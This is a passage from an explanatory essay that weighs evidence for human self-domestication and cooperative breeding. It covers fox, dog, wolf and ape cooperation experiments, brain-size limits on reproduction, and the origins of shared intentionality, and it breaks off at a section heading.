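The researchers began by comparing 11 tame fox kits with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old. After several play sessions to get the animals used to the room, an experimenter pretended to put food in both of two bowls but left it in only one. She then pointed and looked at the bowl with the food while a colleague let the animal go. Over 18 trials the kits chose correctly well above chance, and as often as the puppies did. Without the gesture they could not find the food, so they were not finding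 it by smell. They also did no better late in the session than early on, which suggests they were not learning what the gesture meant during the test.

The tame kits followed the gesture more often than kits from the control line, which had not been bred for tameness, did on the same test. But the control kits also did better than chance, so they could already use a pointing hand to some extent.

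Another pair of experiments used toys instead of food. In the first, which tested 17 kits from each line, the experimenter pointed at one of two toys and touched it so that it moved and made a small noise, then pushed both within the kit's reach. Every kit played with one of them. Tame kits preferred the toy the experimenter had touched, while control kits showed no preference. In the second, an object moved the toy and no hand was visible. The two lines did not differ significantly, and the control kits were more likely to choose the toy that had moved.

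This looks like a difference in performance. The control kits noticed moving toys well enough and seem to have been put off by the hand. *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* reports a similar pattern across several species, in which domesticated animals do better than their wild relatives when a clue comes from a social partner but not when it comes from another source. *Man's Underground Best Friend* reports that domestic ferrets also show more dog-like social skills than wild ones.

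The foxes are limited evidence about humans, however, because the breeders selected for attraction to people and the experiments measured attention to a person. The experiments did not test whether tame foxes had become better at understanding other foxes, which would be the closer parallel to people becoming better at understanding one another.

### Dog and wolf puppies

Adult dogs follow human gestures better than apes do, but most have lived with people for years and could have learned the skill. Puppies have had less time to learn. Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, aged five to 18 weeks. The dog puppies were more attracted to people, followed their gestures better and made more eye contact, although the wolves had spent more time with people. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-restraint that involved no social cues.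 So the dogs' advantage was specific to dealing with humans, and it appeared too early for long training to explain it.

Wolves can make up part of the difference between them and dogs in using human cues. *A simple reason for a big difference* (2003) describes tests on wolves and dogs that had equal early contact with humans. The wolves found hidden food when a familiar person touched the right place, and to some extent when the person pointed, but they did less well than the dogs. The researchers then trained both groups on a simple task before giving them an impossible version of it. The dogs looked back at the human, while the wolves did not. The paper concludes that the key difference is the dog's readiness to look at a human face. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* discusses a later experiment, which found that intensive socialisation and regular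 training also reduce some of the other differences.

Some wild species with no history of domestication also seem to understand that a human gesture is meant to inform them. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* cites dolphins and seals as examples. These animals had usually spent years working with people.

If domestication mainly changes what an animal looks at, and how soon it feels safe enough to look, then step 2 of the mechanism is enough to explain most of these results. But performance and ability are not sharply distinct in a skill that improves with practice. A puppy that watches faces from eight weeks old has far more chances to learn from them than one that looks away, and by adulthood the two may differ in what they understand as well as in what they attend to.

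### Chimpanzees, bonobos and the sharing of food

Self-domestication would have made humans more tolerant of one another, so experiments in which two animals of the same species work together are more relevant than experiments that pair an animal with a human. Chimpanzees understand much of what this cooperation requires. According to Hare, they know when they need help and recruit the more skilled of two helpers. They have difficulty sharing the food afterwards.

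Melis and colleagues (2006) measured how readily pairs of chimpanzees shared food, then gave each pair a task in which both had to pull a rope at the same time to bring food within reach. Pairs that shared peacefully tended to cooperate without being taught, while pairs that did not share mostly failed. Chimpanzees that had succeeded with one partner stopped cooperating when the researchers paired them with a less tolerant one. Since these chimpanzees already understood the task, this is clear evidence of a difference in performance rather than understanding.

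Such tolerance is rare in chimpanzees. Hare reports that only a small minority of pairs in a group will work together for food, even when it is easy to divide, and that none do when they have to take turns or hand food over.

Bonobos did better than chimpanzees when Hare and colleagues (2007) put the food in a single place, where one animal could easily take it all. Even the chimpanzees with the most practice at cooperating failed. Bonobos with no experience of the task succeeded, sometimes for just four pieces of apple, and on average they split the food equally. Hare attributes this to the way bonobos defuse tension through play and sex. He also reports that when two males are about to enter a room with food, bonobos show a rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, while chimpanzees show a rise in testosterone, which prepares them to compete. He acknowledges that at least one other comparison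 of how the two species share food disagrees with his.

The bonobos' success is better evidence that tolerance lets animals use skills they already have than that it gives them new ones. Bonobos pay more attention than chimpanzees to where a person is looking, but they are no better at using human gestures to find food. Hare regards this kind of communication as the foundation of human culture, so bonobos seem to have acquired a tolerant temperament without the ability that matters most to his argument.

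### Wolves that cooperate better than dogs

Marshall-Pescini, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Importance of a species' socioecology*, found that wolves cooperate with each other better than dogs do. We would expect the reverse if domestication makes animals more tolerant and tolerance makes them cooperate.

The researchers worked at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, which raises wolves and dogs in the same way and keeps both in packs. Gizmodo reports 12 wolves and 14 dogs. The researchers threaded a rope through a tray of food that lay out of reach. The tray slid forward if two animals pulled both ends of the rope together, but the rope came out if one animal pulled alone.

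*A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* (Marshall-Pescini, Basin and Range, 2018) breaks the results down by pair. Without training, five of seven wolf pairs got the food at least once, and the best pair succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. One of eight dog pairs succeeded, in a single trial. After training, three of four wolf pairs succeeded, in 14 to 92 per cent of trials, while one of six dog pairs succeeded, in a single trial.

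The dogs were interested in the tray but would not work at it together. One investigated while the other stood by or wandered off. Dogs generally behave similarly around food, with a dominant dog taking it over and subordinates keeping their distance. Wolves quarrel over food, but the subordinates still get to eat. After a fight, wolves often make friendly contact with their opponents, whereas dogs stay apart.

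The result confirms that tolerance helps animals cooperate, but it contradicts the assumption that domestication made dogs more tolerant of each other. It also shows that avoiding conflict is different from being tolerant. Dogs avoid conflict by keeping away from each other, which leaves them few chances to discover that they need a partner. A species could become much less aggressive in this way without getting any better at working together.

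In the follow-up, the researchers tried to help the dogs by giving them an experienced partner. They trained two high-ranking dogs to operate the apparatus and to wait 30 seconds for a companion, and a third had already learned to cooperate without special training. The researchers then paired these dogs with inexperienced packmates. The average success rates were:

| | Dogs | Wolves |
|---|---|---|
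| Both partners inexperienced | 0.3% (8 pairs) | 11% (7 pairs) |
| Dominant partner experienced | 19% (6 pairs) | 63% (5 pairs) |

Experience helped both species, but a dog with an expert partner did only slightly better than two inexperienced wolves. Dogs in these pairs were about as likely as wolves to be active at the apparatus together, so Marshall-Pescini and colleagues think that tolerance can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the wolves may also have better understood how the task worked, including the need for a partner. If so, the undomesticated species had the greater ability, but five pairs of wolves and six pairs of dogs are too few to settle the question.

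### Replies on behalf of the dogs

One reply is that pack dogs are unusual, since pet dogs had already passed a rope-pulling test after step-by-step training. The wolf researchers' answer, published by their university, the University of Veterinary Medicine, Vienna, is that owners of several dogs teach them to put up with one another. Marshall-Pescini also argues, in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Wolves Work Together While Wild Dogs Do Not*, that free-ranging dogs are a better guide than pets to the early stages of domestication.

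Pet dogs don't always cooperate either. *Pet dogs prefer to work alone than to engage in a challenging, cooperative task* (Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 pairs of dogs from shared households whose owners reported no aggression over food. The dogs played a **stag hunt**, a game in which each player can work alone for a small reward or join the other for a large one, but gets nothing if the other doesn't join in. To cooperate, one dog had to pull a rope while the other pulled a drawer with its paw. In a comparison group, dogs could get the better food by working alone, so they had no material reason to cooperate.

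Both dogs chose the joint option in only 5 per cent of trials, and pairs that needed each other for the better food did no better than the comparison group. In an earlier stag hunt that the paper describes, chimpanzees coordinated 91 per cent of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the chimpanzees had more training and the dogs had to pull at the same moment and with similar force. The dogs may simply not have wanted the sausage enough to make the effort.

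Dogs do better on easier tasks. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pairs of dogs had to coordinate their approach to openings in a fence to get food. The dogs succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, and a follow-up found dogs as successful as wolves. However, the dogs in the original experiment did not seem to watch each other, and may have solved the problem independently. Together, these studies give no sign that domestication made dogs better at cooperating with each other, though they don't show that dogs are incapable of it.

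A more promising reply is that dogs are the wrong model. Raviv, Jacobson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* that self-domestication increases friendliness within a species, whereas dogs became friendlier mainly towards humans. Dogs' failures with each other would then be irrelevant. This is reasonable, but it also rules out the farm foxes as evidence for human self-domestication, since breeders selected them for friendliness towards humans too.

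Raviv and colleagues propose elephants as a better model. Elephants cooperate in rope-pulling tests, rarely injure one another seriously and help companions in distress. But Raviv and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is anecdotal. Elephants also have no living undomesticated relative close enough for a comparison like the one between dogs and wolves, so researchers cannot tell whether elephants became tamer or were always this tame.

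The wolf researchers propose the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis in *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*. It holds that dogs inherited their cooperative skills from wolves, which hunt, defend territory and raise young together. On this account, domestication redirected these skills towards people more than it changed how well dogs cooperate. *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* (Range, Kassis and colleagues, 2019) reports that both species can also recruit a human partner in the rope-pulling task.

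### How peaceful are bonobos?

Without dogs and foxes, the argument from other animals relies heavily on bonobos. If female alliances tamed the males, as Hare argues, aggressive males should have had fewer offspring, and male bonobos should now be less aggressive than male chimpanzees.

In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) checked both expectations by following individual males in three bonobo communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. They recorded 521 aggressive acts by 12 male bonobos and 654 by 14 male chimpanzees. The chimpanzee total is higher because the observers spent much longer with chimpanzees. The bonobos committed 2.8 times as many aggressive acts per hour of observation, according to The New York Times (2024).

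The additional aggression was between males, and bonobos still had the higher rate when the researchers counted only acts involving physical contact. Compared with chimpanzees, male bonobos attacked females less often and female bonobos attacked males more often. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more. University of Minnesota's *The not-so-gentle bonobos* (2024) adds that aggressive male bonobos were more likely to mate with females around ovulation, when conception is most likely. This mating advantage is the reverse of what Hare's account predicts, at least for bonobos today.

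*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) covers 101 chimpanzees in nine zoo groups and 88 bonobos in 13. After adjusting for group size and the ratio of males to females, the researchers found similar rates of aggression in the two species, both overall and for acts with physical contact. Aggression went more from males to females among chimpanzees and more from females to males among bonobos. It also varied a great deal between groups of the same species, and some bonobo groups were among the most aggressive in the sample, according to the University of Antwerp's *The “peaceful bonobo” myth may be overstated*.

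Zoos remove many of the pressures of life in the wild, such as the need to find food, which may explain why the two studies give different rates. Neither study supports the idea that bonobos are generally less aggressive.

Hare praised Mouginot's study and told The New York Times that parts of the hypothesis "clearly need refinement". But he also said, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't," a difference that counts of aggressive acts don't capture. Male chimpanzees sometimes kill infants as well as rivals, while researchers have recorded at most one possible killing by bonobos. The frequency of aggression is a poor measure of its severity, because one killing may do more harm than many scuffles.

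This is a fair point about bonobos, but it does little to support the comparison with humans. On Wrangham's account, humans fight little day to day but kill in planned coalitions. Bonobos seem to fight often day to day but not to kill in coalitions. This looks close to the opposite of the human pattern, although we can't tell from a count of bites and chases which of them were reactive.

The results are weaker evidence against the claim about cognition. Tolerance around food predicted success in the cooperative tasks, and male bonobos that fight at dawn can still share apples with a partner later in the day. Bonobos may have become tolerant because females hold power, without any general selection against aggressive males. In that case, they would still be evidence that tolerance helps apes cooperate, but not that self-domestication makes apes tolerant.

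### Temperament in people

Comparing individual people tests this more directly. Hare describes work by Wellman and colleagues (2011), who observed young children's temperaments and tested whether the children understood that another person can believe something false. The least aggressive and most socially reserved children understood this earliest. In a brain-imaging study by Beyer and colleagues (2014), women played a competitive game and decided how to punish opponents who had provoked them. The women who startled most easily showed the least activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

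Both findings fit the idea that a less reactive person has more attention to spare for what others are thinking. But they are correlations, and the children's results could have other causes. For example, adults may have longer conversations with calm children. The children who did best were also reserved, whereas the fox breeders selected animals that eagerly approached people. Hare reports that bonobos and human children are more cautious about unfamiliar things than the other apes are, so quiet watching may help more than sociability does.

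### Adding self-control

Tame animals have not developed anything like human culture, so tameness can't be enough on its own. This is why Hare gives self-control such a large role. A calm animal feels less of an urge to snatch food, but one with self-control can resist the urge when it comes, which allows it to tolerate others in many more situations. Hare thinks bonobos have poor self-control around others and that this limits how well they communicate.

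He links self-control to brain size through a study by MacLean and colleagues (2014), who tested more than 550 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two tasks. In one, the animal saw food inside a transparent tube and had to reach round to an open end instead of grabbing straight at it. In the other, an experimenter repeatedly hid food in one place and then, in full view, hid it somewhere else, and the animal had to resist going back to the old place.

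Species with larger brains did better. Among primates, absolute brain size explained up to 70 per cent of the variation between species, while neither the complexity of their social lives nor the amount of fruit in their diet predicted success. MacLean and colleagues suggest that this is related to the density of neurons, which stays about the same in larger primate brains but falls in the larger brains of other animals. A primate brain twice the size therefore has about twice as many neurons and room for many more connections between them.

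Humans have by far the largest brains of any primate, so on this trend they should have the most self-control. Hare proposes that self-control increased gradually as the brain grew, and that selection for friendliness then reduced emotional reactivity late in human evolution. As evidence for the late change, he cites Cieri and colleagues (2014), who compared 13 skulls of *Homo sapiens* from before 80,000 years ago with 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago and more than 1,300 recent ones. Brow ridges and faces became smaller over the same period in which tools and ornaments became more varied. Hare takes this to support his view that tolerance helped inventions to spread. But denser populations would also have given people more neighbours to learn from and, if McCall is right, might have changed their faces too.

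The self-control tasks also differ greatly from the behaviour Hare wants to explain. Reaching round a tube requires an animal to suppress a mistaken movement, whereas letting a rival eat, or not hitting back after an insult, means giving up something the animal wants or accepting a risk. The same brain mechanisms may be involved in all of these, but the comparison between species does not show that they are.

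Child development raises another difficulty. Wobber and colleagues (2014) tested children and about two dozen chimpanzees and bonobos every year from age two to four. At two, the children already did better than the apes on social tasks, as Herrmann and colleagues had found. By four, the children's scores on these tasks were almost perfect, while the apes had improved little. Yet children have no more self-control than other apes until they are about six, so superior self-control of their own can't explain two-year-olds' head start in social understanding.

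Hare replies that domestication makes development start earlier and last longer, as with the tame foxes, which became open to people earlier and stayed open for longer. He argues that in humans, social skills came to appear earlier while the brain regions responsible for self-control came to mature later. This would explain why children develop social skills before self-control. It also changes the argument, because early social skill now comes from a shift in the timing of brain growth, and self-control matters mainly for how adults use that skill.

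Brain size alone cannot explain what was special about *Homo sapiens*, because Neanderthals had brains of similar size and should have had similar self-control. Hare therefore has to attribute the difference to temperament. Since domestication tends to shrink brains, he accepts that something other than selection for friendliness must have driven the earlier growth of human brains, perhaps an increase in body size or the extra energy from cooked food.

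## How shared infant care could have permitted larger brains

Cooked food could have supplied some of the energy for a larger brain, as Hare suggests, but animals with large brains also grow up slowly and have few young. If brains kept getting larger over generations in a species whose mothers raised their infants alone, births would eventually become too rare to replace the dead. According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, our ancestors avoided this because other group members took over some of the infant care, so mothers could have children at shorter intervals.

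### The limit on brain size

Isler and van Schaik (2014) report in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that the brain uses 20 to 25 per cent of a human's energy at rest, and over 60 per cent of a newborn's. Large brains also take a long time to grow, so primates that have them start breeding late and leave long gaps between births. They also tend to live longer, which gives them more years to breed.

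To find out whether the extra years make up for the slow start, Isler and van Schaik (2008), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, compared species by their maximum growth rate, written *r*max. This is the rate at which a population would grow in ideal conditions, with no deaths before the end of the breeding years. A rough formula for it is:

*r*max ≈ ln(*D*) / *T*

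Here *D* is the number of daughters a female bears over a full reproductive life, *T* is the average age of mothers when they give birth, and ln is the natural logarithm. If *D* is 1, each female replaces herself, so the growth rate is zero. Longer gaps between births lower *D* and starting to reproduce later raises *T*, so both reduce the growth rate.

Isler and van Schaik found that *r*max falls as brain mass rises, and that longer lives do not fully compensate. They concluded that each lineage has a "grey ceiling", a brain size beyond which its populations are no longer viable. Populations close to the ceiling recover so slowly from a crash that they easily go extinct. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) puts the ceiling for primates without helpers at about 665 cubic centimetres. Average brain size in female great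 apes ranges from 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos to 434 in gorillas, compared with 1,213 in women.

The figure of 665 is imprecise because it extends a trend well beyond the brain sizes of living apes. Isler and van Schaik describe their own estimate of 600 to 700 as tentative. But women's brains are almost twice the supposed limit, so even a large error would leave humans above it.

### What a shorter birth interval does

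Suppose a mother can bear young for 25 years. Among nomadic foragers without contraception, the average interval between births is about 3.3 years, according to Burkart and colleagues. For an ape such as the chimpanzee, 5.5 years is a reasonable approximation. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical ape whose larger brain has lengthened the interval to eight years. The growth rates are based on mothers giving birth at an average age of 27 and half their young being female. The last column shows the case where half the young survive to adulthood.

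| Interval between births | Births in 25 years | Maximum growth per year | Offspring reaching adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years (foragers) | 7.6 | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| 5.5 years (ape) | 4.5 | 3.0% | 2.3 |
| 8 years (larger-brained ape) | 3.1 | 1.7% | 1.6 |

A population needs about two surviving offspring per mother to replace itself. The ordinary ape just reaches this number, but the larger-brained ape does not, even though its maximum growth rate is still above zero. If half the young survive, births can be at most 6.25 years apart for the population to replace itself. Women start having children later than apes do, which lowers the forager growth rate. If women's average age when giving birth is 32, the rate falls to 4.2 per cent, still well above the ape's.

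A mother without help could not get the forager result just by conceiving more often. She would have a new baby while the previous child still needed food and protection, and if fewer than about 26 per cent of her children survived, the population would shrink despite the extra births. Helpers can feed and watch the older child, so the mother can wean it early and become pregnant again without abandoning it. Across primates, species with more allomaternal care nurse for a shorter time and have more young.

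Human life history has the combination we would expect from this. Robson, van Schaik and Hawkes, in *The Derived Features of Human Life History*, found that humans have the slowest lives of the great apes, with a later first birth and a longer adult life, but wean early and have shorter intervals between births. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* adds that hunter-gatherer adults also die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees, so human populations can grow faster.

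The table holds survival constant, but larger brains may improve it. In *Slowly but Surely*, Song and van Schaik (2025) examined how many young females reach breeding age in wild populations of 18 primate species. Survival was higher in species with large brains for their body size, and the difference was already present in the first year. They think this is probably because larger-brained parents are better at protecting and feeding their young.

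If 64 per cent of its young survived, the hypothetical ape could replace itself without helpers while giving birth every eight years. The maximum growth rate leaves out this benefit because it assumes that nobody dies. Song and van Schaik accept that larger brains still reduce the maximum rate, but they no longer think that larger brains inevitably reduce actual reproductive success. Eighteen species are a small sample, and none of this shows that an ape could reach human brain size without helpers. But the evidence does make the ceiling look less rigid than Burkart and colleagues suggest when they call an ape with a human-sized brain and no helpers "demographically impossible".

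### Upright walking and early birth

In humans, shared infant care, helpless babies, large brains and cooperation in getting food reinforce one another, so Burkart and colleagues ask which change could have started the process. They argue that it was extensive shared care, and reject three alternatives.

The dates do not fit well with the alternative explanation that upright walking created the need for help with infants. On this account, walking upright reshaped the pelvis and narrowed the birth canal, so babies had to be born earlier and more helpless, and their mothers needed help. But human ancestors walked upright for millions of years before their babies' brains kept growing fast after birth, as modern babies' brains do, and a narrow canal became a serious problem only once brains were large. Mothers may also have had company at birth long before they needed it. Marmosets give birth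 among other group members, who often carry the infants straight away.

Another proposal is that selection favoured early birth for its own sake. A baby outside the womb sees faces and hears speech while its brain is still very adaptable, and this might make it a cleverer adult. How early human babies actually arrive depends on what one measures:

- The zoologist Adolf Portmann thought they were born a full year too soon.
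- Human newborns have about 30 per cent of their adult brain mass, against 40 per cent in chimpanzees. By this measure they are seven months early.
- A statistical model based on body size, brain size and way of life predicts a human pregnancy of 11 months, which makes them only two months early.
- Comparisons using hundreds of developmental traits put human newborns at about the same stage as newborn apes, except that they are much slower to move about.

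Premature babies who survive in good health do worse than other babies, whereas Burkart and colleagues reason that they should do better if early stimulation is so valuable. In a study of 1.2 million Danish children that the paper describes, those born earlier had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background. Among the 227,403 young men with available IQ scores, those born more prematurely scored lower. Hospitals also get better results when they shield premature babies from light and noise.

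The Danish results are good evidence that more stimulation is not always better, but they are a weak test of the evolutionary proposal. A baby born at 28 weeks today has lungs, gut and brain that evolved for birth at 40. If selection had gradually made birth earlier, it would also have adapted these organs to the new date. Controlling for diagnosed illness does not remove this difference between preterm babies today and babies who evolved to be born earlier. The results show that birth well before the present date is harmful, but leave open whether the evolutionary shift from a later date to the present one had some benefit.

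Even if early birth was beneficial, it could start the process only if helpless babies led others to help. Burkart and colleagues compared 26 primate species from 14 families, allowing for how closely the species are related. In species whose infants receive a lot of care from individuals other than the mother, newborns had a slightly smaller share of their adult brain mass. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but it may come mainly from marmosets and tamarins, which usually have twins. Sharing the womb could explain the twins' small size at birth.

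Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of the measure in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. The share of brain mass present at birth also depends on the size of the adult brain, so if adult brains grow larger and newborn brains stay the same size, the share falls without any change in when babies are born.

The correlation cannot show which came first, and Burkart and colleagues rely more on other evidence. Many rodents have helpless young and no helpers, and some recent work on birds suggests that helping evolved before helplessness. They also argue that a mother who could not raise a more helpless baby alone would have left no descendants, so help must already have been available. This argument is persuasive for a large change, but if babies became slightly more helpless as helpers became slightly more reliable,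 neither had to come first.

### Whether better food would have been enough

The most serious rival explanation for larger brains is better food. Meat, shellfish and cooked food could have supplied the energy a large brain needs. Burkart and colleagues agree that diet was important but give two reasons why it could not have started the process alone.

They argue that rich food is hard to get, and that a woman who can move freely might find enough for herself but not for a helpless baby as well. Yet by their own account, babies became so helpless largely because brains had grown. Before that, a mother would have carried something more like a young ape, which clings to her while she feeds. Their argument explains why mothers came to depend on help later, but not why help had to come first.

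The better argument is demographic. Extra food supplies the energy for more brain tissue, but children with larger brains still take longer to grow up, and somebody has to look after them. Even so, diet could have shortened birth intervals somewhat. Burkart and colleagues themselves note that helpers can feed infants meat and other rich foods much earlier than tough plants. A mother could do the same, and so wean earlier. Burkart and colleagues don't estimate how much difference this would have made.

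Comparisons among living primates support diet more strongly than help with infant care as an explanation for larger brains. Isler and van Schaik found that maximum lifespan and a stable diet through the year together explained about half the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates. Adding newborn weight raised this to 79 per cent, and adding allomaternal care and group size raised it only to 82.5 per cent. But few primates receive much help, so help could easily have been decisive in one lineage while making little difference to the overall figure.

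In the same paper, Isler and van Schaik suggest that extensive help with infants arose from cooperative hunting. Males who hunted or scavenged together would have had more meat than they could eat in one sitting, so they would have shared it, and some would have gone to mothers and children. Cut marks on the bones of large animals go back about 2.5 million years, whereas the earliest evidence Isler and van Schaik cite of people supporting the sick or injured is 1.8 million years old. They caution that there are few fossils of early *Homo* from between 2.5 and 2 million years ago, so the order of the dates may be an accident of preservation.

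Van Schaik is also a co-author of the 2025 paper, which reverses this order. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether shared care or shared food came first. They favor care because a general willingness to share seems to evolve easily alongside it, and because cooperation between adults uses some of the same hormonal mechanisms as infant care. But their scenario for early *Homo* includes males defending the group on the open savanna, then scavenging and hunting together, and sharing the meat.

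The argument against diet as the explanation therefore succeeds only in part. Richer food probably could not have taken brains from ape size to human size if mothers had no help, especially since *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* notes that *Homo erectus* also had a larger body to feed than earlier members of the human line. But the evidence does not show that help came before the better food. If the food was meat that men shared with mothers, the change in diet and the help began together.

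Fossil teeth could in principle settle whether shared care came before larger brains, because they preserve traces of how fast a child grew and when it stopped nursing. Burkart and colleagues cite dental studies suggesting that *Homo erectus* had extensive help with infants before brains reached modern size, and that australopithecines, small-brained relatives from before *Homo*, had begun weaning earlier. However, teeth can't show who fed the child. Early weaning could have resulted from helpers or softer food, and Robson and colleagues warn that dental development is an imperfect guide to the pace of an ape's life.

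### The grandmother hypothesis

Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, thinks that the decisive helpers were grandmothers. Hawkes (2013), in *Primate Sociality to Human Cooperation*, sets out the proposal in roughly these steps:

1. As the climate changed and forests retreated, the foods that newly weaned children could gather for themselves became scarce.
2. Mothers who stayed in the open country had to feed their children for longer.
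3. Older women near the end of their fertile years could now leave more descendants by feeding their grandchildren, because their daughters could have the next baby sooner.
4. Women who stayed vigorous for longer could help more grandchildren, so selection favoured longer lives in both sexes.

Women's fertility still ended at about the same age as in other apes, so longer lives added helpers without adding childbearing years. This longer lifespan raised the birth rate only through the help older women gave.

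The idea came from observing the Hadza, East African hunter-gatherers whose women past childbearing bring in a great deal of food. A simulation by Kim and colleagues (2012) tested whether such help could have transformed an ape's life history. The simulated population began with apelike lifespans, so fewer than 1 per cent of carers were old enough to be helpful grandmothers. Each carer could look after only one child at a time, and grandmothers could not take children under two. Even with so few helpers, lifespans evolved into the human range, and children matured later. Hawkes calls the model an extreme simplification, and as she describes it, it does not include brain size. It therefore supports the evolution of long lives and short birth intervals but does not test whether brains then grew.

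Critics objected that women in ancestral groups probably left home to find mates, which would have separated grandmothers from their daughters. Hawkes replies that living hunter-gatherers have no such fixed pattern, and the simulation lets older women help any child, related or not.

The disagreement about men is harder to settle. Hawkes accepts that men contribute much of what mothers and children eat, but says that they often provide food for the whole group instead of their own families, and that what they do as fathers varies widely. She concludes that our ancestors did not depend on fathers. Isler and van Schaik suspect that help from females would not have been enough without meat from males. They add that nobody can yet say when grandmothering began. There is better evidence for long-lived grandmothers in living societies than for shared carcasses in the deep past, but it can't show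 which helpers mattered two million years ago.

### Whether humans are cooperative breeders

Smaldino, Newson and colleagues (2013), in *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, argue that raising human children takes more than two parents. Some evolutionary psychologists have instead described humans as having two-parent care, as many birds do. The paper notes that mothers in every known culture have help. Among South American hunter-gatherers studied by Hill and Hurtado, a husband and wife could not get enough food for their family alone. A hunter might be ill, injured or unlucky for months, and his children then depended on other families' meat. In several small-scale societies, a father's death or absence often made no difference to whether his child survived, presumably because others helped.

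These are good reasons to think that two parents are often not enough. But Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, object that studies of allomaternal care count fathers together with other helpers. A link between such care and larger brains could therefore come entirely from species with attentive fathers. They still count humans among the cooperatively breeding primates.

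Humans are also unusual cooperative breeders. Burkart, van Schaik and Griesser (2017), in *Looking for unity in diversity*, list three features of human childcare that other animals lack: helpers past reproductive age, extensive food sharing among adults, and a thorough division of labour between the sexes. Isler and van Schaik add that cooperative breeding in mammals usually evolves in monogamous families, while most human societies are not strictly monogamous. They suspect that it evolved differently in humans.

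The label for shared infant care hardly matters when explaining birth intervals, because a child can be weaned early whether its food comes from its father, grandmother or neighbour. The label matters more when researchers use marmosets and tamarins as models for human evolution, because these monkeys may resemble us in how much help they give but not in who gives it. Primate species in which breeding females share infant-care duties with one another tend to have larger brains, but allomaternal care (care by anyone other than the mother) is not generally associated with larger brains.

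### Why the spare energy went to brains

Marmosets and tamarins have small brains for their size, and use the help they get to produce more young. Thornton and colleagues regard this as a basic problem for the hypothesis. A mother with helpers has energy to spare, but selection could favor using it for more offspring, larger bodies or longer lives. Lack of time does not seem to explain the marmosets' small brains, since their lineage split from that of their nearest relatives without helpers about 20 to 22 million years ago, while humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago.

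Isler and van Schaik reply that monkey helpers mostly carry infants rather than feed them, and that much of a monkey's brain growth happens in the womb, where helpers have little effect. Human children's brains grow mostly after birth, and other people give them food for years. Burkart and colleagues add that humans, unlike marmosets, descended from an ape ancestor whose brain was already large and slow to develop. These differences explain why help could have met the energy needs of larger brains in humans but not in marmosets. The benefits of larger brains would still have had to outweigh the energy they used.

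Isler and van Schaik argue that almost any animal would benefit from being cleverer, so species differ mainly in whether they can sustain the larger brain this requires. Thornton and colleagues ask which problems made a larger brain more advantageous than another child. They also report that Burkart and van Schaik have conceded that cooperative breeding itself poses no especially demanding cognitive problems. Shared care may still have made people more or less willing to cooperate, but the demographic argument does not depend on this. Mothers with reliable helpers could have raised large-brained children whether those children used their intelligence to find food, learn from one another or outwit their rivals.

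## From shared care to prosocial motives and shared intentionality

Help with infants may have supplied the energy for larger brains, but that energy doesn't explain why young children use their brains to learn from and work with other people. Two further arguments try to explain this through shared care. In the helpers' route, selection gave the fathers, grandmothers and older children who looked after infants a wish to help, which then extended from babies to everybody else. In the infants' route, babies had to win care from several people and so became good at reading and pleasing them. Both arguments are meant to explain shared intentionality, and whether either succeeds depends on how demanding that ability is.

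### What shared intentionality involves

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, break the ability down into several parts. The partners have a joint goal, and each understands the other's role well enough to take it over. They communicate to help each other, and they feel committed until both have what they wanted.

Young children do all of this to some degree. Unlike chimpanzees, a child who has already received her reward keeps working until her partner gets his. Children who have watched a partner's job know what to do when they swap roles, whereas chimpanzees apparently don't. Three-year-olds who want to abandon a joint task even signal to their partner that they are leaving before they go.

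Chimpanzees can attempt a joint task without signalling to their partner or checking what the partner is doing. Tomasello and colleagues describe a stag hunt game, run by Bullinger and colleagues, in which each of two chimpanzees had to leave a modest food to help get a better one. When a partner was present, the chimpanzees ran for the better food about 90 per cent of the time. They did not signal first or look round a barrier to see what the partner was doing. They seem to have assumed that the partner would come.

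The demanding part of human collaboration is that partners know together what they are doing. Two foragers may each notice the same beehive without knowing that the other has seen it. They share attention to it only if each knows that the other has seen it, and knows that the other knows this about them. Tomasello and colleagues call this recursive mind reading, because the layers could go on forever. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, suggests that a single loop may be enough. He calls it reflexive metacognition, or thinking about what somebody else thinks about one's own thoughts.

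Even toddlers seem to want others to understand their requests, as well as wanting the thing they ask for. In an experiment by Grosse and colleagues that Planer discusses, the experimenter waited for 18-month-olds to ask for a toy by pointing and whining. If a child wanted the cow, she held out the cow while saying that she was sorry, but the child couldn't have the horse. Children often repeated the request, although the right toy was in front of them. They did not repeat it when the experimenter understood them and simply refused. Planer adds that the mental process behind this may be much simpler than an adult's deliberate reasoning about minds.

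He knows of no good evidence that other apes can do even this much. If they can't, they lack more than children's interest in sharing, and adding a new motive to an ape's mind would not be enough to explain the difference.

### The helpers' route

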